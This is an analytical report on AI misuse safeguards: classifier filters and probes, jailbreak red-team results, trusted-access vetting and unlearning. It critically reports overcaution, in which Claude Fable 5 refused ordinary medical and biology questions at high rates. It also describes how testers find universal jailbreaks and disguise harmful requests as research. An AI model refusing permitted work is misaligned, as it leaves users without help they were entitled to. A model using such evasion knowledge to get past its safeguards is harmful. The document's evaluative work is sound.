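The second system used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the model without classifiers. No human red team attacked it, so the strongest evidence of protection came from the first system, which was too restrictive to use.

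Widening the rules also made the filter flag more harmless content. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a different set of rules to compare it with the original prototype, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for the chemical-weapons system.

### The January 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in three stages. The first replaced the separate input check with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer together with the request that led to it. Many answers are hard to judge alone; "The second one", for example, could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. The exchange classifier halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers.

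The next version was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger, more accurate one. Because a flag at the first stage led only to a second check, the small classifier could be oversensitive without annoying users. It still accounted for about 77% of the compute the system still needed, because it had to read everything.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with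 roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training a probe to work partway through an answer is difficult because the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, which the probe should not learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a block. In training, they gave the most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

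In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic later used the same arrangement in Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

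To measure the burden on users, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system silently on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests. To measure protection, they had testers spend about 1,736 hours trying to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

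| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

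The saving in computing is clear, but the gain in protection is less certain because the final rate depends on a single discovery. If the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the bounties and questions partway through the series.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. The paper compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade.

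Testers in the bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks of the older design and one of the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testers in the programme found none for the final system either, but the cascade's example shows that such a result can be weak evidence of resistance to skilled attackers.

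### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has the longest independent record of testing leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

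Filters have nonetheless made attacks slower. AISI measured how long an expert needed to break the protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours. Protection outside biology was often much weaker, and more capable models weren't reliably better defended. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each developer put into its safeguards.

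Outside tests have also improved the filters. Anthropic reports that after British and American government testers developed a universal jailbreak against its earlier safeguards, it responded by changing their underlying design instead of patching that one weakness.

Before Fable 5's release, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI later ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would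 need more than $14,000 to find one. Finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These prices are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI warns that its test sets a minimum standard and doesn't certify any model as safe. For some of the models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A cost of $14,000 would discourage many amateurs, but a state weapons programme could easily afford it. In biology, however, Anthropic worries most about well-resourced attackers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the version with fewer safeguards) concludes that the unprotected model could significantly help them.

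The hours and dollars an attack takes therefore can't be converted directly into residual risk. An analyst also needs to know how many attackers would spend that much, what they could do with the answers, and how likely the developer is to notice them first. Anthropic, which relies partly on detection, says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help with this, but that retention also discourages some legitimate use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to put its private questions through the model under those terms.

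Independent evidence has become harder to get for some newer models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Outsiders can still find weaknesses after release, but by then the model is already in use.

### Why nearly all flagged requests are harmless

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose that a service handles 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 0.05% of the traffic and catches 95 of the 100:

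- Requests flagged: 100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000
- Harmful requests among them: 95
- Harmless requests among them: 50,000 − 95 = 49,905
- Harmless share of flagged requests: 49,905 / 50,000 = 99.81%

Even if a filter flags only 0.05% of requests, most of those it flags may be harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 10,000 out of 100 million requests were harmful and the filter caught 9,500 of them. It would flag 50,000 requests in total, and 81% of those would be harmless. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate, but the other figures are invented for illustration, since nobody knows how many requests are harmful or what share of them the filter catches.

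A flag is therefore very weak evidence about the person who sent the request. If each request came from a different person, a developer that banned every flagged user in the first case would ban about 525 innocent people for each harmful one. Rerouting is much easier to justify, and a developer can reserve suspensions for accounts with a suspicious pattern over time.

By the same figures, if each needless block wastes ten minutes, legitimate users lose roughly 8,300 hours in total, or 88 hours for every harmful request caught. That loss is small compared with the harm prevented if even a few of the harmful requests caught would have contributed to a serious attack, but the filter would have achieved very little if all of them came from curious teenagers.

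Needless blocks also fall unevenly across subjects. Wybitul found that 0.85% of requests on Claude.ai concerned the biology of pathogens. If the same share held in the example and every needless block fell on that subject, the filter would stop nearly 6% of harmless pathogen questions, over 100 times its average rate. Cunningham and colleagues saw a hint of this in their tests, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

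The five harmful requests that get through are harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are independent only if each needs a different way past the filter. An attacker with a universal jailbreak may get every answer by the same method, so a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests on average could still miss every request from that attacker.

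### The cost in Claude Fable 5

The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose filters cover much more. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the burden was plainly larger.

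Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI reported asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being moved to a weaker model. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

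An average score can hide such a loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. In one set, Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and in the other, every refusal counted as a failure. Between the two sets, the score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

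Both GPQA figures correspond to ways that flagged requests were actually handled. Anthropic's own apps sent them to Opus 4.8 automatically, so a user would have seen performance close to the higher score. Through the programming interface that outside software uses, flagged requests were refused unless the developer had turned on rerouting. The drop of almost 38 points therefore measures the performance lost by refusing, and much of it disappears when a good substitute answers instead.

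*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of the model through that interface, without rerouting. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble American medical licensing exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which are about research abstracts. On RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, it refused 99.4% of cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these sets.

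The refused questions were often easy. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three of the other models answered 215 of those correctly. Many of the refused RareBench cases involved inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, for which many countries screen newborns. Rewording the prompts helped little, and Fable 5 still refused about 91% of the previously refused RareBench cases.

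Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell from outside whether the biology classifier caused every refusal, and they ran each question only once. Anthropic's announcement had led them to expect that refused questions would go to Opus 4.8, and they were puzzled that none did. The difference between Anthropic's apps and its programming interface probably explains this.

Their results also suggest that when rerouting works, users lose the most on the difficult problems for which people seek out the strongest model. On MedQA, Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% and Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, so a student whose questions were rerouted would hardly notice. On a harder set of specialist questions with clinical images, Opus 4.8 scored 62.3% and Fable 5 scored 80.2% on those it answered.

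Cybersecurity users had similar trouble. In late June, Anthropic added a classifier to end the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5, and it flagged even more harmless coding and debugging requests. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, found that the filters interrupted about 35% of the tasks, including some ordinary science problems. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, but the interrupted tasks may have been harder.

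### The August 2026 retuning

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Most of the benefit goes to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions.

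A cut this large could mean that the filter now misses more dangerous requests, but if at least 85% of the old flags were harmless, Anthropic could have removed that many without letting any harmful request through. This is plausible, because the base-rate calculation suggests that well over 99% of flags are likely to be harmless when attackers are rare. With so few correct flags, the filter could have lost half of them or none in an 85% cut, so the figure is almost no help in judging how well the filter protects.

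A developer can reduce false positives by raising the classifier's threshold, but this gives up some protection. Training a classifier to better distinguish harmless requests from those it should block can reduce false positives without that loss. Anthropic describes its new classifier as better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but the company's diagram also shows a narrower safety margin. Anthropic says it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not publish a miss rate for either version.

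Other research suggests that a filter can get better at both blocking dangerous requests and allowing harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology questions, compared 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a wider safety margin than before and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Part of the drop in false positives may come from new rules, however, because Fable 5.1 now allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities.

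None of this tests the retuned biology filter. FAR.AI published its results on July 29, before the change, and Okonkwo and colleagues also tested the older version. Developers' claims were already hard to compare before then. In May, *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, observed that claims of lower false-refusal rates in science rested on "no shared evidence base".

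A narrower margin is most likely to let through requests that an attacker has disguised as ordinary research, which Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to do. A test with openly harmful questions could therefore show no change even if protection had fallen. It would be better to give the same red team equal time against both versions of the classifier and publish the results side by side, along with each version's miss rate on a fixed set of disguised requests. Anthropic has the old classifier and could do this without revealing any attack.

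Whether the new filter stops as much misuse as the old one also matters for the necessity step. If it does, the old filter would fail even the strict version of that step today. The old filter could still have been necessary in June, when the better classifier did not exist and, by Anthropic's account, the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. If the new filter stops less misuse, the choice depends on whether the remaining risk is still below the threshold T, which can't be determined from the published figures.

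Professional biologists gained much less from the retuning than other users. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which now go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it plans to rely on verified access for that work.

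## Restricting who may use the model

A virologist and a would-be attacker can send the same request, and a filter that checks only the wording can't tell them apart. Restricting access lets the developer also consider who is asking. Under an arrangement known as trusted access, the developer checks its users and gives those it has verified capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Experts can then do work that a filter would interrupt, but safety depends on how well the developer chooses them, and people it doesn't choose may have no access at all.

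### What developers check

In the simplest arrangement, the developer lets only a few selected partner organisations use the model. The developer can examine each partner's security and reasons for wanting the model, but may know little about the employees who will send the requests.

People can apply to be verified. An identity check establishes a person's name, which helps investigators after an incident and may deter anyone who doesn't want to be traced. A professional check can also confirm an employer or a licence to handle dangerous pathogens, but neither check can establish what someone intends to do.

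Developers can also limit the tasks that approved users may perform. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a successful applicant posted online, lists activities that the company would no longer block by default, including basic penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), red teaming and hunting for bugs for rewards. The approval covered one organisation account, so a team with several accounts had to apply for each.

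The crudest limits are by country or nationality, as in the US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. A passport or billing address is easy to check but says very little about whether someone is dangerous. Such limits can also leave some defenders without access while others working on the same problem have it. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, after the June order, a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 with government approval, while Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to other partners in the US and abroad.

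### One request through a tiered scheme

Wybitul proposed a scheme in 2025 that combines verification with limits on tasks. Before launch, the developer and outside experts divide a field into categories by risk and decide which credential each one requires. The example for pathogen biology has three levels:

| Risk level | Example | Credential required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
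| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Proof of identity |
| High | Features of viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The model begins to answer, and a classifier labels the answer high-risk. The system then checks the user's account and allows the answer if it finds a biosafety certificate. If it finds only proof of identity, it stops the answer and tells the user which certificate is missing. That user could still get a CRISPR protocol, and someone with no credentials could get a textbook explanation of how viruses infect cells. When the classifier is unsure of the risk category, the developer can let the model finish, log the exchange, and review it before the user sees the answer.

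Wybitul puts the question about surface proteins at the highest level, though it sounds ordinary, because an attacker can pursue a plainly harmful goal through a series of questions that each look harmless. A filter may let every one through. Under the tiered scheme, the attacker also needs a credential, so getting past the filter is not enough.

To set the levels, experts would have to break a dangerous project into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying a pathogen, and judge how often each component serves harmless ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists both chemical weapons and their precursors. However, some components may be essential to harmless work, and for these the experts would have to choose between a strict level that blocks many researchers and a lenient one that helps some attackers.

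The scheme still needs a classifier, so the classifier's misses add to the mistakes in vetting. As an invented example, suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, and 10% of harmful requests come from people who have managed to get the credential. If the two failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that the model answers is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 14.5%

A filter that blocked the whole category for everyone would let through only 5%. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer if a developer offers verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, because the checks can be strict enough to deter the vast majority of adversaries. If stricter checks cut the 10% to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. The added risk can therefore be small but is never zero, and a developer that presents verification as a pure gain for users should count that risk.

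Requiring verification for material that the model now gives to everyone reduces risk but adds to the burden. To estimate an upper limit on that burden, Wybitul imagines a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. Such a system would affect 0.85% of conversations. Wybitul thinks developers would probably accept this, since existing classifiers wrongly refuse around 0.5% of queries. But the 0.85% figure comes from matching keywords in the topic labels of free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai, so it leaves out business accounts and the API, which professional laboratories may use more. Wybitul presents the scheme as a concept and did not test it.

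### Programmes running in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model, then Anthropic's newest and strongest, went to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Partners may use it only for cybersecurity, according to *Project Glasswing*, a summary based on the model's system card.

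Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project in June from roughly 50 organisations to about 200. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack on it could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

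By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic separately reported that the model had flagged 6,202 such flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the unexamined ones are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical. This is good evidence that a restricted model can still do a lot of useful work. The figures don't show how much of that work an older model or an ordinary security team could have done, because they include no such comparison.

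Anthropic has since made more use of access by application. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, and organisations with beneficial uses in biology or cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences programme offers professionals several Claude models with Anthropic's more permissive biology safeguards, so it is the main alternative for researchers whose requests Fable still diverts.

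OpenAI controls access to its strongest cybersecurity capabilities through a programme called Daybreak. On November 5, 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model tuned for security work. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation must have access to Daybreak Red, the programme's highest level, and then get separate approval to use this model. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributes the small initial release to concern that attackers could use the model to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

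The test results give the concern some basis. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. In addition to vetting users, it trains the model to stay within the scope that a researcher sets, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

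In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI first considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can make beneficial research much harder.

On September 30, 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is a broader restriction than limiting access to GPT-6 Cyber, which mainly denies people help with security work. People who can't use Argon lose whatever advantage it has over Google's public models in any subject, including many that pose no danger.

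### How vetting can fail

A dishonest applicant can invent a purpose, borrow someone's identity or submit a forged certificate. Cheap checks offer limited protection against this. The identity services that Wybitul suggests for moderate-risk material cost less than $2 per user, and they mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. They would do little to stop a state weapons programme, which can put forward real scientists who hold real credentials.

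Accounts can also change hands after approval. TrustList reports that OpenAI requires Daybreak Red organisations to use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. With single sign-on, staff log in through their employer's system, so the employer can cut off someone who leaves. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. These measures make theft harder, but they can't stop an authorised employee from taking money to run requests for someone else.

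Insiders are the hardest case because their credentials are real. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Their profession did not guarantee a harmless purpose, whether or not their accounts were verified. Anthropic detected them through their use of the model, which is a reason to keep monitoring users after approving them. Monitoring matters even more when a developer approves a whole organisation, because one decision may cover thousands of people.

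Filters have at least some public test results, but the case for vetting rests mostly on argument. Wybitul gives no measurement of how often attackers would get past vetting. When Anthropic announced the larger Glasswing, it reported how many flaws its partners had found, but not how many applicants it had wrongly approved or how many accounts outsiders had taken over.

A clean record in a small programme would not show that a much larger one would be safe. Suppose 200 organisations used a model for a year and none misused it or lost control of an account. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% a year, because at that rate a group of 200 would have about a 5% chance of having no failures that year (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 1.5%, a programme with 200,000 organisations would have about 3,000 failures a year. The rate might also rise as the programme grew, since later members would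 probably include some with weaker security than the first 200. Few of these failures would lead to a catastrophe, but a cautious estimate of residual risk has to allow for them.

The number of approved users therefore works much like a filter's threshold. Approving more people reduces the burden on legitimate users but increases the chance that an approved user is dangerous or careless. A developer could measure this risk by sending its own reviewers fictitious applications, some modeled on honest applicants and some on dishonest ones, and publishing how many of each they approved. It could also pay testers to try to take over accounts at partners that agreed to the test.

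Neither vetting users nor filtering stops someone who has stolen the weights, so theft is no reason to prefer one measure over the other. Approving more users of a hosted model doesn't create more copies of the weights, so the risk of theft need not grow with the programme.

### Who is left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Glasswing included about 200 of them in June, which is at most one in a thousand. The loss is smaller than this share suggests, because a flaw that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs is repaired for everyone who uses the software. Anthropic also says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, so more searching would not make software safer at the same rate. But partners also use the model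 to write patches, and maintainers without access have to write theirs with a weaker tool.

A programme's rules can exclude people without mentioning them. Independent researchers have no institution to sign a service agreement and often lack the kind of company login system that Daybreak Red requires. Small laboratories may have excellent scientists but nobody to prepare an application. Price is another obstacle. TrustList reports that GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

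People in poorer and smaller countries face further barriers. Some governments don't issue the biosafety certificates that a scheme might require, so Wybitul recommends manual approval for researchers in those countries. Glasswing's emphasis on attacks that could affect more than 100 million people also favours large markets. The failure of a power grid or hospital network in a country of five million could not directly affect that many people, however much its citizens depend on it. Anthropic says it intends to reach many more countries.

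Delay disadvantages even those who eventually get access. The next 150 Glasswing partners joined about two months after the first were announced. A water company that joined in June had spent that time without a tool that some of the world's largest technology firms were already using to find and repair flaws. A delay may be worth accepting if the developer uses it to check security properly, but applicants should know how long a decision will take and how to challenge a refusal.

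Applicants also give up some privacy, because verification links their real names to their requests. This creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, which is especially serious in security work, where a log of a company's requests may reveal flaws it hasn't yet fixed. Wybitul suggests that developers use tools that analyse conversations without exposing individual users.

Finally, early access can help firms that are already large. Glasswing's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, and a start-up competing with them didn't have access to the same model. The project also included the Linux Foundation and, later, other nonprofits, which makes it less one-sided but doesn't help the start-up. A developer could reduce this advantage by reserving places for small firms and independent researchers, or by publishing objective criteria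 that any organisation can try to meet.

### Whether restricting access is milder than filtering

Supporters of trusted access consider it less restrictive than filtering everyone, because it lets the people who need the model most continue their work. In the earlier invented example, a filter took 20,000 hours a year from legitimate users. Suppose that 15,000 of those hours fall on 1,000 professionals, 15 hours each, and that 800 of them get verified after three hours of paperwork each. They regain 12,000 hours and spend 2,400, so the total burden falls to 10,400 hours. The 200 who can't get verified still lose 15 hours each, and some of their competitors now have a better tool.

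Critics can reply that people outside the programme can't use the model at all. A filter interrupts only some requests, but a student without access can't use the model even to improve an essay. In the same example, restricting the whole model led to a loss of 200,000 hours a year, ten times the loss from the filter. The people excluded also had no say in the criteria and may never learn why they failed to meet them.

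The two arguments concern different designs. Exempting verified experts from a public filter is less restrictive than applying the filter to everyone, whereas closing the entire model to the public is more restrictive than releasing it with a filter. A developer can justify closing the model under the necessity step only if the filter would leave too much risk. Exempting experts adds some risk, so it could not have made the filter in the invented example acceptable, because that filter had already failed to meet the threshold.

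Anthropic's decisions in June 2026 show how quickly the least restrictive effective intervention can change. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cybersecurity capabilities. On that assessment, a closed release was the mildest effective option. A week later, the company released Fable 5 to the public with very broad filters. Once it considered those filters good enough, it could no longer justify withholding the whole model from the public, although security professionals still needed verified access for the work the filters blocked.

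The benefit of a closed release also fades as competitors catch up. Anthropic predicted in the same announcement that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Making Mythos Preview public would then add little risk, while restricting it would still burden the defenders who are excluded. A developer that closes a model to the public should therefore set a date to review the decision and use the time before then to help defenders fix as many flaws as possible.

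## Unlearning a capability in a trained model

Output filters and access checks leave the hazardous capability inside the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it, so that an attacker who got past a filter or stole the weights still couldn't use it. It also costs far less than training a new model. But current methods may only make the hazardous knowledge harder to reach, and they tend to damage harmless knowledge too.

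### The ideal result

Unlearning research began with privacy. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may also want its influence removed from any model trained on it. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) gives a standard definition of unlearning. The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone.

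Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every property B that a finished model might have, an unlearning method must satisfy:

P(unlearned model has B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has B) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, and otherwise it is approximate. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and a retrained model would have a 10% chance of answering a dangerous question correctly. The unlearned model's chance can then be at most 10% × e^0.1, or about 11%. Nobody can check such a bound directly for a large language model, because it would take many expensive training runs, so researchers rely on test scores.

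The definition fits a person's records better than it fits a hazardous capability. A developer may be able to find every document about one person, but it can't list every document that helped a model learn to reason about viruses. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that formulas for toxic molecules can be worked out from high-school chemistry, and that removing all of that chemistry would probably go too far. In safety work, the forget set is therefore a sample of texts used to represent a subject, and someone has to decide what the subject includes.

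### RMU step by step

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training in reverse, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes this as notoriously unstable at scale and often harmful to unrelated abilities. In 2024, Li and colleagues published an alternative, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP questions. Newer methods have surpassed RMU, but researchers still use it as a standard comparison.

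RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on other text. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects the two sets of text. Li and colleagues used research papers behind the WMDP questions as the forget set for biology, and relevant passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
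2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer and draws a random direction, u, which stays the same throughout.
3. The model processes some forget text. The forget loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from c·u, a point a long way out in the random direction.
4. Both models process some retain text. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are.
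5. The developer adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the combined loss, then repeats the process with more text.

With h(t) for the edited model's activations on token t and h₀(t) for the original model's, the losses are:

Forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget text

Retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

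The number α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, c·u is (6, 8) and α is 100. If the model's activation on a hazardous token starts at (1, 2), the forget loss is (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61. The retain loss is zero because the edited and original models are still identical. After some training, the edited model might produce (5, 7) on the hazardous token, for a forget loss of 2. Its activation on a harmless token might have moved from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), for a retain loss of 0.01. The total loss is then 2 + 100 × 0.01 = 3, down from 61.

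Later layers can't use the displaced activations, so the model tends to produce gibberish on hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP and with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
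| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance score on the WMDP biology questions but only 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU. SCRUB, an older method, left the biology score at 43.8% and the model barely able to hold a conversation. These scores are for the current set of WMDP questions and may differ slightly from scores on the first version.

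Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn chemistry because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The balancing step requires the same judgment.

### Suppression and removal

A model may score near chance because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. Bogen and colleagues call the first removal and the second suppression. They count output filters as suppression, and some researchers also call these filters unlearning. Marino and colleagues, however, reserve the term "unlearning" for methods that change the model's parameters, which is closer to how developers choose among safeguards.

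A low test score doesn't show whether a capability was removed or only suppressed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model is running and leaves its weights, and therefore all the knowledge in them, unchanged. The model's WMDP cybersecurity score still fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, which is close to guessing and slightly below RMU's score. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

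Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak against Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The jailbreak succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Two prompts are a very small test. They also conceded that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

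A more demanding test is to train the model further and measure how quickly it regains the capability, a process researchers call relearning. If it relearns quickly, most of the knowledge was probably still there. Similarly, an adult who spoke French as a child may recover it in a few weeks, while someone who never learned it needs years.

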